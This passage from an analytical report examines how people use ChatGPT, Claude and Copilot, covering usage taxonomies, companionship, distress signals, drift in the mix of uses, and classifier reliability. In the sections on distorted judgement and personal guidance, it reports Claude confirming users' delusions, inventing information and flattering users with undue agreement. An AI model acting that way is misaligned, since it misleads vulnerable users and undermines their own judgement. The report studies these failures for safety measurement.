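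### Local uses inside global categories

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran OpenAI's published topic prompt on their donated conversations. The broad categories came out almost the same as in Signals, although the people, period and unit of count all differ:

| Topic | Four-country panel | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 22.0% | 20.2% |
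| Writing | 21.5% | 21.4% |

They then grouped each country's conversations by similarity, without fixed categories, and found large differences between countries. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2 per cent of conversations. Current affairs made up 7.0 per cent in Nigeria, and self-reflection 5.5 per cent in Brazil. Earning money online made up 5.7 per cent in India and 5.9 per cent in Pakistan. Questions about religion were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

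Roy Chowdhury and Garimella are partly right to blame OpenAI's taxonomy for merging such uses. It has no labels for religion or online earning, so OpenAI would have to add them. But it does have separate detailed labels for translation and for health and self-care, and OpenAI's 2025 study reported a share for each. Signals merges those labels into broader topics, so OpenAI could list translation there without a new classifier.

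Recruitment may also have enlarged some of these groups. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that people who do paid tasks on Clickworker are more likely than most to ask how to earn money online. The rankings therefore show which local uses exist and are worth testing, but not how common they are in each country.

With the transcripts in hand, the researchers could also find errors in their own labels. Their classifier put about a fifth of recent conversations under "expressing", meaning that users mainly shared feelings or reflections. One author read a sample, from which 194 conversations remained after unclear cases were dropped. Only 35 per cent of the conversations that the classifier called expressive really were, and it had found 78 per cent of those that were. If these rates hold generally, the true share is

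20% × 0.35 / 0.78 = 9%.

In OpenAI's 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues put 11 per cent of messages in a similar category. The apparent twofold difference between the panel and ChatGPT users overall could therefore be mostly classifier error, though a sample of 194 is too small to be sure.

Ma and colleagues classified most of the 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat as work, compared with about a third of messages in Signals. Different definitions probably explain part of this gap, because Ma and colleagues counted academic and technical requests as work, while OpenAI's prompt refers to paid work. Their data also come from WildChat's users and start in 2023. To isolate the effect of living in Australia, they would have to apply the same prompt to WildChat conversations from other countries.

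### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check how well OpenAI's published prompts work on conversations they can read. OpenAI tested its classifiers on WildChat, according to Grounding Page's summary of the 2025 study, so others can repeat that test. But the error rate may be different on ChatGPT conversations, because even collections with the same mix of categories can contain very different text, as Suh and Chang showed.

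Outsiders can also compare a developer's tables with each other, which is how they found the two figures for June 2025. A donated panel can show that a published share is plausible, as the four-country panel does for OpenAI's broad topics, but it can't confirm that the company sampled at random, applied its exclusions as described or labelled its own traffic accurately. When a panel's results differ from the company's, outsiders usually can't tell whether the cause is the panel's membership or the company's method.

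Totals also can't show whether the model's answers were good. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the four-country panel to assess the safety of ChatGPT's replies to real health questions. This would be impossible with Signals because it publishes only how often each topic comes up.

Donated histories could be much more useful if developers cooperated. With the donors' consent, OpenAI could release the labels its system gives to their conversations, and independent readers could check them. OpenAI could also publish how the donors' mix of uses differs from that of all its users. Researchers would then know how far to trust each panel and could correct for the differences that OpenAI's categories capture, though not for any others.

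To verify the published shares, independent auditors would need to read a random sample of conversations from the full logs in a secure room at the company. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to check the common categories, since it would measure a share of 20 per cent to within about 2.5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Reading the conversations would intrude on users' privacy, and most users consider them sensitive. Auditors could reduce the intrusion by asking users' permission first, but they would then miss everyone who refused, as the panels do.

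## Studies of companionship and emotional use

Conversations in which users turn to a chatbot for comfort or company are among those they would least like an auditor to read. Companionship use, in which a person seeks company, a relationship or emotional closeness from the model, makes up a small share of traffic in developers' logs. But some of these users are isolated or suicidal, so that share is a poor measure of its importance. Published figures range from under 0.5 per cent of conversations to nearly 70 per cent of people, mainly because researchers count different things.

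### Claude's logs

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) sampled about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025. The study used Claude to remove conversations that mainly produced content, such as cover letters and short stories, and then to look for six kinds of "affective" conversation: counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic role-play and sexual role-play. A conversation could have several labels, but role-play counted only if the user had sent at least four messages.

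Affective conversations made up 2.9 per cent of the sample. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1 per cent. Anthropic attributes the last figure to Claude's training, which discourages such role-play, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people want it.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a check for gaps in these categories. Claude judged separately whether a conversation was emotionally significant to the user, and 86 per cent of the significant ones had at least one of the six labels. The rest were often about medical information, dreams or poetry, which Anthropic deliberately left out as information-seeking. The 2.9 per cent therefore probably excludes conversations in which someone frightened by a lump asks what it might be.

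Anthropic also argues that a few heavy users don't drive its results, because no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. This is weak evidence. Suppose Anthropic sampled one conversation in 100, and everyone who used Claude for companionship did so twice a day. Each would have 26 such conversations in 13 days, and those who appeared in the sample at all would appear

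26 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99²⁶) = 1.13 times

on average. The figure is therefore compatible with companionship use that consists entirely of daily users. Anthropic acknowledges that it did no user-level analysis and so can't say much about emotional dependence.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed individual users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues such as loneliness, affection towards the model, or the model calling the user by a pet name. They concentrated on people who had been among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day.

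Among about 6,000 of these heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, often in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. Users in the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. An average hides this pattern. If 95 users show a cue in 1 per cent of their conversations and five show it in 60 per cent, the average is about 4 per cent, which matches neither group.

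These results can't show how common emotional use is across ChatGPT, because the researchers deliberately chose heavy voice users. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. The classifiers do seem somewhat valid, however, because among about 400 people who had also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the main classifiers more often.

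### The randomised trial

The two organisations also ran an experiment, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

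Participants ended the month slightly less lonely on average, but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the time of year could explain both changes. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. A breakup during the month, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to use ChatGPT.

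With daily use held constant, voice users ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. This comparison is less reliable than random assignment suggests, because voice also led people to talk for longer. People using the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text users. When only people with equal use are compared, the groups are no longer purely random.

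Participants in the trial also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, the group a safety engineer would worry about most.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of both weekly users and messages. To convert the first into numbers of people, one needs a user count from about the same time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, cite a 2025 report of over 800 million weekly users, which gives

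800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people a week

with signs of emotional reliance. The other figures convert in the same way:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in several rows, so the numbers can't be added. The two shares for suicide are also defined differently, because the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

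For emotional reliance, the share of users is five times the share of messages. In mid-2025 the average ChatGPT user sent about 25 messages a week. If that still held in October, each person with signs of reliance sent an average of about

25 × 0.03/0.15 = 5

such messages in the week. Even for these people, most messages may be about something else.

The period measured matters as much as the unit. The yearly total could range from 1.2 million, the same as the weekly total, if the same people show signs of reliance every week, to about 62 million if they are different people every week. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing monthly and yearly shares. It warns that all these estimates may change materially as its methods improve, partly because its classifiers produce false alarms, which matter more when real cases are rare.

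These shares describe people's circumstances, not how well ChatGPT responds to them. OpenAI estimates that after an update to GPT-5, replies fell short of its standards 65 per cent less often in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80 per cent less often in those showing emotional reliance. Such an improvement could greatly reduce harm even if the number of people in distress stayed the same.

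### Conversations that could distort judgement

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, measured a different danger. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values. In one pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

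The study covers 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed those with no apparent relevance, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) showed the potential for severe distortion of reality, as when Claude confirms a delusion or invents information. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

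Sharma and colleagues' 0.076 per cent is close to OpenAI's 0.07 per cent for psychosis or mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counts people by their own apparent symptoms, whereas Sharma and colleagues count conversations and rate them partly on Claude's replies. If Claude stopped confirming delusions, their figure would fall even if just as many deluded people used it. The figure already reflects both how often deluded people use Claude and how often Claude confirms their delusions, so multiplying it by a failure rate from a laboratory test would count the failures twice.

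The overall average also obscures differences between topics. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations, so a product with the same model but fewer programmers would probably have a higher overall rate.

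The severity ratings are less certain than the precise percentages make them seem. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, that counts "severe" as a match for "moderate", and the headline figure depends on telling those two apart. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

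To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users or the people who leave ratings had changed. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also got a thumbs up more often than average, so a developer who judged its model by user ratings alone could make the problem worse.

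### Companionship in donated histories

*Bowling with ChatGPT* shows how much the unit of analysis can change the result within one dataset. Its 300 donors, recruited through the survey site Prolific, each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. GPT-4o labelled each turn according to whether the user treated ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion.

The share of donors with at least one companion turn in a month rose from about 40 per cent in May 2024 to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2025. Over the same period, companion turns rose from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent of the average donor's turns. Companionship therefore looks more prominent when measured by how many donors did it at all than by how much of their use it made up.

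The higher figure is also the more fragile. The donors averaged about 117 turns a month while active. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled just 1 per cent of turns as companionship, and its errors were independent, then

1 − 0.99¹¹⁷ = 69%

of typical donors would have at least one companion turn a month without ever seeking company. GPT-4o's labels for these roles were right 72 per cent of the time in a check against human readers, so errors on this scale are plausible. Heavier use would also push the figure up over time even if people's habits stayed the same. The rise in the average share of turns is better evidence that companionship grew.

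The companion label is also broad, covering any social or empathetic exchange on a fairly equal footing. Role-play was the most common topic of companion turns, at 43 per cent, followed by mental health at 24 per cent. Companion turns made up 35 per cent of turns in voice conversations and about 14 per cent elsewhere, which fits OpenAI's finding that people show more emotion when they speak.

### Four kinds of use that studies mix together

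Someone who types "what a day" is expressing a feeling. Someone who asks how to apologise to a sister wants advice about a human relationship. A player who asks the model to speak as a pirate is role-playing, while a person who talks to it every evening because nobody else will listen is seeking companionship. The published shares depend heavily on which of these a study includes:

| Category | Source | Share | Unit |
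|---|---|---|---|
| Neither asking nor requesting work, including self-expression | OpenAI's 2025 study | 11% | Message |
| Personal guidance of any kind | Anthropic, 2026 | 6% | Conversation, one per user |
| Guidance on relationships | Anthropic, 2026 | 0.7% | Conversation, one per user |
| Any affective use | Anthropic, 2025 | 2.9% | Conversation |
| Companionship or role-play | Anthropic, 2025 | under 0.5% | Conversation |
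| ChatGPT as companion | *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 14.2% | Turn |

The two rows on guidance come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. The 6 per cent guidance share is twice the affective share from a year earlier, but the categories differ, so the figures don't show that emotional use doubled. Guidance includes questions about medicine doses and credit card debt, and it excludes conversations in which a lonely person wants to talk but doesn't ask what to do.

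Relationships accounted for 12 per cent of the guidance conversations. Claude agreed too readily or gave undue praise in 25 per cent of these, compared with 9 per cent of all guidance conversations. Relationship conversations therefore made up about a third of the cases in which Claude did this. A tester who saw only the figure for all guidance conversations would not know to focus on those about relationships.

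Role-play and companionship are especially hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which users had built romantic relationships with an AI, with names and anniversary dates. In over half of them, the user explicitly said that the relationship was real and not role-play. Classifying these conversations as role-play would group them with ones that users treat as fiction.

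Conversations that change direction cause another problem. Suppose a university student spends 15 turns on a chemistry problem and then five on having no friends on the course. The rules in each study would probably label this as follows:

| Study | Rule | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Topic based on the first five turns | Tutoring |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Each turn separately | Up to 25% companion |
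| Anthropic, 2025 | Whole conversation, several labels allowed | Companionship or interpersonal advice |
| Phang and colleagues | Any emotional cue in the conversation | Emotional |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Whole conversation, main topic only | Guidance only if the student asks what to do |

If the student had asked for an essay instead, Anthropic's 2025 filter might have removed the whole conversation as content creation. Anthropic found such changes of direction in longer conversations, where coaching and counselling sometimes turned into companionship. OpenAI has since noted that signs of risk can be buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A label based on the opening turns is the most likely to miss these changes and signs.

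### Why surveys give higher figures

Surveys often ask whether people have ever done something. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 28.5 per cent of participants had ever used a companion chatbot such as Replika or Character.ai. They had volunteered for a study of chatbots, so the figure for all adults may well be lower. The trial's figure is still more than 50 times the share of Claude conversations that involve companionship or role-play.

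The two figures needn't conflict. For example, in a group of 100 people who each have 20 chatbot conversations a month, 30 might have tried a companion chatbot, but only two might still seek company from one, in four conversations a month each. A survey of the group would find that 30 per cent had tried one. In a log of the group's conversations for a month, 8 of 2,000, or 0.4 per cent, would involve companionship.

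The survey and the log also cover different products. Fang and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 queries a second for Character.ai, or about 1.7 billion a day. That is about 70 per cent of the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT each day in July 2025, although the two companies may count differently. If the figure is roughly right, most companionship use takes place outside the logs of ChatGPT and Claude. People who want sexual or romantic role-play have a particular reason to use products other than Claude, since Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content.

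Surveys and company data can also differ because they cover different ages. Claude.ai is open only to adults, and OpenAI's Signals data exclude accounts with a declared age under 18. A survey of teenagers could therefore find that most of them use AI for companionship without contradicting either company's published figures. OpenAI has some information about teenagers because it sends safety notifications to parents who have linked their accounts to their children's. The share of linked teenage accounts that trigger a notification each month would be a useful first figure, though it would miss teenagers whose parents haven't linked accounts.

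## How quickly the mix of uses changes

A usage share describes one period, and the mix of uses may be quite different a year or two later. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and Search Engine Journal give these shares of messages from version 3.0 of OpenAI's Signals data:

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
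| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −12.7 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +2.0 |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% | +3.5 |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | −8.9 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
| Self-expression and other | 7.6% | 16.9% | +9.3 |

The last row is 100 minus the sum of the other rows. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the share of messages about work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent over the same period.

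Writing's share fell by about 0.8 percentage points a month until June 2025, then by 0.3 points a month. Seeking information made up between 10.7 and 12.1 per cent of work messages in every month from July 2024 to July 2026, then jumped to 13.9 per cent in August and 15.2 per cent in September. The jump isn't seasonal, because the share stayed within the earlier range in the same months of 2024 and 2025.

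On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 per cent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to people moving their coding from chat to its API, which in these figures includes Claude Code. On the API, the top ten tasks rose from 28 per cent of traffic in August 2025 to 33 per cent in February 2026.

Agentic use has also grown. Anthropic reported in its study of Claude Code that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. The value of the typical Claude Code task, which Anthropic estimated from freelance job postings, rose by about 25 per cent in seven months. Between November and February, automated sales outreach at least doubled its share of API traffic, as did automated work that monitors markets or proposes investments.

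This growth probably explains some of the fall in technical help on ChatGPT, since Signals excludes Codex. Much of the coding has moved to products that can also run the code, so a tester who saw only Signals might wrongly conclude that code needs less attention than it did in 2024.

### New users and existing habits

The mix of people who use ChatGPT has changed. Users with typically feminine first names sent 42.2 per cent of messages in July 2024 and 51.8 per cent in September 2026. The share from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3 to 30.6 per cent, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7 per cent.

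The change in the proportions of men and women among users can't explain the fall in work use by itself. Even if users with masculine names had written only about work and the others never had, a shift of 9.6 points between the two groups would have lowered the work share by only 9.6 points, and it fell by 19.4. But new users may differ from earlier ones in ways that age and first names don't capture.

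Researchers have to follow individuals to tell whether the mix of uses is changing because new users arrive or because people change their habits. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of them were probably new users. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. They also took a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to see how the overall mix was changing.

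Over six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of Copilot conversations, while more complex research rose from 12.7 to 19.2 per cent and text generation from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent. On the measures that Hicke and Tomlinson summarise, such as the complexity of messages, the overall change was about three times as large as the change within individuals. Most of the overall change came from people who joined later and used Copilot differently from the start. The same trends appeared among people active on at most four days, who had little time to change their habits.

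The daily sample also left out established users, so Copilot's full traffic probably changed more slowly than these figures suggest. Individual changes can cancel out in an average, for instance if one person switches from lookups to writing while another does the opposite.

OpenAI's 2025 study came to a different conclusion about ChatGPT. It grouped users by when they had signed up and attributed most of the growth in non-work use to changes within these cohorts rather than to new users. But a cohort's mix can change even if nobody in it changes what they use ChatGPT for. Suppose two people sign up in the same month, one who uses ChatGPT only for work and one who uses it only for recipes, and each sends ten messages a week. If the second person later sends 30, work falls from 50 to 25 per cent of their combined messages. The study also found that users sent 50 per cent more messages a day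 six months after signing up. OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by following a fixed group of users and averaging each person's work share with equal weight.

OpenAI also found that after six months, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. This count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, even if someone tries a task once and never returns to it. Hicke and Tomlinson counted the kinds of request separately in each quarter of a person's history and found that the variety fell by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. These results can both be true if people try many things once but return to only a few.

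Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. They analysed the opening messages of 2,032 regular WildChat users from April 2023 to May 2024, and counted a request or phrasing as new if it differed enough from everything the person had written before. Users' phrasing settled within about five sessions, but they kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate. According to the formulas the researchers fitted, an average user had made about 14 kinds of request after 20 sessions but had used only three or four kinds of phrasing.

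Regular WildChat users aren't typical, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users as a whole most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. Still, the study shows why stable habits offer limited reassurance, since a person may use a chatbot in the same general way for a year and first ask it something dangerous late in that year.

### New products, new models and new methods

People can also change what they do because the product has changed. Images and other media more than quadrupled their share of ChatGPT messages, and OpenAI's 2025 study found a spike soon after ChatGPT gained a better image generator in spring 2025. A better model can make people experiment again. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users began to vary their phrasing more when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

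A new product may also explain the recent jump in information-seeking at work. Around July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports that OpenAI recommends ordinary chat for quick questions and Work for larger jobs. If people followed this advice and Signals doesn't count Work, quick questions would make up a larger share of the remaining work messages. OpenAI says that Signals excludes Codex but doesn't mention ChatGPT Work, so this is only a plausible explanation. Publishing message counts alongside the shares would show whether people were asking more questions or bringing fewer large jobs to chat.

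On Claude.ai, several causes overlap. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent between November and February while coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent. Suppose that students on holiday accounted for the whole fall in coursework and that nothing else changed. Coursework would then have dropped from 19 conversations to about 11 for every 81 others, and the personal share would have risen to

35 / (35 + 46 + 11) = 38%.

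Holidays can therefore explain about three of the seven points. Anthropic also mentions that many casual users joined from around February, and the personal share would also rise as coding moves to the API.

Some apparent changes come from differences in method. The mismatch between OpenAI's 2025 study and Signals affects work use too. Non-work use rose over time in both, yet the study put it above 70 per cent in June 2025 and Signals puts it at 67.8 per cent in September 2026. Anthropic's figures are also inconsistent. Its September 2025 report put coding or computing tasks at 36 per cent of use, and later reports put them at 34 per cent in November and 35 per cent in February. But the report covering February also says that their share of Claude.ai use had fallen by 18 per cent since August. That would take 36 per cent down to about 30, so these figures can't all use the same definition.

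Version 3.0 of Signals raised the monthly sample from 300,000 to 1 million messages and revised the earlier months. Chance alone should rarely move a 20 per cent share by more than 0.2 points between samples of these sizes. A larger revision would mean something else had changed, such as which accounts were still eligible. Rijo notes that OpenAI applied a stricter privacy setting (ε = 1) from July 2026. The extra noise is far too small to have caused the jump in information-seeking at work that came just afterwards.

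### Weekends, hours and deadlines

The mix also changes within a week. Personal use of Claude rises by almost 15 points at weekends, about twice its rise between November and February, so a sample from a Wednesday would be a poor guide to the following Saturday. Anthropic found that Claude Code is also used differently at weekends, when work on data storage and the internal parts of applications falls and automated trading and games gain share.

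Within a day, people ask for news most often at 7 a.m. and for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Sampling whole weeks at all hours averages out these cycles, but not an annual event. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They were about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th.

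May is probably a quiet month for tax questions, so the peak may be less than eight times the yearly average. But a monthly figure would hide most of it. If the other 28 days of April had matched May, the month's average would have been

(28 × 1 + 2 × 8) / 30 = 1.5

times May's level. If a model misstated a tax rule, many of the people it misled would ask within those two days, perhaps before a monthly check found the error.

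### Measuring the total change

Total variation distance combines the changes in all categories into one number. If p and q are the old and new shares of category i, it is

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The shares always add up to 100 per cent, so the rises equal the falls, and the distance is simply the sum of the falls. Writing's fall alone puts the distance between July 2024 and September 2026 at 12.7 points or more. Adding technical help gives

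12.7 + 8.9 = 21.6 points.

At least 21.6 per cent of the July 2024 messages would have had to be about a different topic to produce the later mix. That minimum would be higher if either self-expression or "other" fell, since the table combines them, but it can't exceed 29.2 per cent.

Finer categories can only increase the distance or leave it the same. Practical guidance rose by two points, for example, but within it, questions about medicines could have replaced questions about gardening.

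The distance also limits how much a change in the mix can raise the failure rate, provided that the rate within each category stays the same. If f is a category's failure rate, the overall rate can't change by more than

TV × (highest f − lowest f).

Without knowing the separate rates, a safety engineer has to allow for the worst case, in which messages move from a topic where the model never fails to one where it always does. Suppose the tolerated rate is one failure in a million messages, and that the model met it in July 2024. With a distance of 21.6 points, the bound guarantees only that the new rate is no higher than

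0.0001% + 21.6% = 21.6001%,

or about 216,000 times the tolerated rate. No model anyone would release fails that often, so the guarantee is useless.

Measuring more often wouldn't help. To guarantee an increase of no more than one in a million, the distance would have to be at most 0.0001 percentage points, but two random samples of a million messages from the same traffic would typically differ by about 0.1 points by chance alone.

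The relative growth of each category gives a more useful limit. If no category's share has grown more than fourfold, the overall failure rate can't have grown more than fourfold either, again provided that the rates within categories are stable. Of the five topics listed separately in the table, images and other media grew the most:

8.8 / 2.0 = 4.4.

If neither self-expression nor "other" grew faster, a rate of one in a million could have risen to at most 4.4 in a million. This limit doesn't apply to a new use, because its share has grown from zero. It can also be wrong when a dangerous use grows inside a broad category, as with the medicine questions.

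### How long a snapshot stays valid

The answer depends on how much change the safety engineer can accept. When the purpose is to choose test cases for common uses, a distance of five points is a reasonable limit, since 95 per cent of the old mix would still match the new one. At the average speeds in the published data, the mix would reach that limit in these times:

| Product and categories | Distance | Period | Time to reach 5 points |
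|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, by topic | at least 21.6 points | 26 months | about 6 months |
| Claude.ai, by work, personal use or coursework | 7 points | 3 months | about 2 months |
| New users of Bing Copilot, by purpose | at least 16.8 points | 6 months | under 2 months |

The figures suggest renewing a snapshot at least every six months for an established chatbot, and every two months for a product that is new or rapidly gaining users. Part of the change in Claude's use was seasonal, and seasonal uses also need a comparison with the same month a year earlier. The table doesn't show that the mix of uses changes faster for Claude than for ChatGPT, because the categories differ.

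For narrow uses that could cause serious harm, even three months between checks may be too long. Automated work on financial markets at least doubled as a share of Anthropic's API traffic in that time, which would at least double its failures per million API calls if the error rate stayed the same. Anthropic now samples continuously, so it could set an alert for any such use whose share doubles within a few weeks.

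Some changes should immediately end a snapshot's validity, such as a new default model, a new tool or permission, a lower price, or access for a new country or age group. Each can bring in uses that the old sample didn't contain. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI brought a version of GPT-6.2 to ordinary chat. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major GPT-6.2 upgrade* reports that it scored 71.7 per cent on OpenAI's internal test of image understanding, up from 47.4 per cent for GPT-6. If the improvement leads more people to send photographs of rashes or wiring, the September figures already understate those uses, even though they were published only weeks earlier.

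A launch that draws people to another product will probably also change the mix of uses on the original product, even if the original hasn't changed. When a developer changes its classifier or sampling rules, it should apply the old and new methods to the same month of data. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the users changed or only the measurement did.

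## Task taxonomies compared, and what hazard analysis needs from them

A tester can see that a dangerous use is growing only if some category separates it from harmless uses. Most published categories serve other purposes, such as linking chats to jobs or showing what people want from a product, and dangerous and harmless requests often share a label.

### The rival schemes

Anthropic matches Claude conversations to the most detailed scheme, O*NET's list of about 20,000 tasks from more than 900 occupations. OpenAI and Microsoft use O*NET's intermediate work activities, which are broader. OpenAI's prompt gives 332 of them as options, including "Research healthcare issues" and "Prescribe medical treatments or devices".

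Many O*NET tasks combine several activities. One pharmacist task, for example, covers advice on drug interactions, side effects, doses and storage. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out that it is often hard to tell which part of such a task applies. They split the tasks into about 16,000 smaller activities, such as "select method", and arranged these in family trees. They assume that if AI can do a general activity, such as writing, it can probably also do the specialised versions below it, such as writing a report. A safety engineer could use the same trees for hazards, so that a warning attached to advice on medicines would also cover advice on sedatives. But the trees, like O*NET, cover only paid work.

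In its ATLAS data, Google relates AI conversations to both occupational tasks and Americans' daily activities. A list of daily activities can include unpaid care, so it is a more promising basis for safety work outside the workplace.

OpenAI developed its 24 topics to understand how people use ChatGPT. Most are kinds of help, such as translation or editing, while a few are subjects, such as health or cooking. The split into Asking, Doing and Expressing describes what the user wants. Chatterji and colleagues introduced it because economists use different models for advice that improves a decision and for work that a machine does in a person's place.

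Anthropic's "economic primitives" are basic measurements of a conversation, such as its purpose and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic's output types describe the main thing Claude produced. Clio's clusters, by contrast, come from the conversations themselves.

The AI Observatory scheme (Longpre and colleagues, 2026) comes from outside the companies. According to MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Observatory analyses conversations from seven existing datasets, collected with users' consent. Suh and Chang matched their collections on three of its labels, "Function", "Topic" and "Multi-turn". Separate labels have a clear advantage over OpenAI's single list, where a letter about an illness can count as health or writing but not both.

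### Agreement with human readers

Researchers usually test a classifier by comparing its labels with those of human readers. Simple agreement is misleading, because two readers who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose each reader labels 30 per cent of messages as work. If they chose those messages at random, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 per cent of all messages. If they actually agree on 93 per cent, kappa is (0.93 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.83.

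Chatterji and colleagues tested OpenAI's classifiers on messages from WildChat. They used 149 messages and three readers for most labels, and 100 messages and two readers for O*NET work activities.

| Label | Kappa between two people | Kappa between the model and the majority of people |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Broad topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
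| O*NET work activity | 0.37 | not calculated |
| Whether the user seemed satisfied | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The two columns aren't comparable, so the model's higher figures in the first three rows don't show that it does better than people. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so anyone will tend to agree with it more than with a single reader. For example, suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question about each message correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree on 68 per cent of messages. Their majority will be right 89.6 per cent of the time, and an equally accurate model whose mistakes are also independent will agree with it on about 74 per cent. In a fairer comparison, Chatterji and colleagues added the model as one more reader. Agreement across the group rose by only 0.02 or 0.03 for these three labels, which suggests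 that the model is about as good as another person.

The low agreement on work activities comes mainly from overlap between the categories. A request for a short story fits both "Develop news, entertainment, or artistic content" and "Write material for artistic or commercial purposes", so two readers may label it differently. The paper's text gives a kappa of 0.27 between the two readers, which is even lower than the figure in its table.

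Among the broad topics, the model most often confused seeking information with practical guidance. A question about a medicine dose could fit either, because it asks for a fact but the answer depends on the patient. The model assigned the practical guidance label too often, and the labels for seeking information, technical help and self-expression too rarely.

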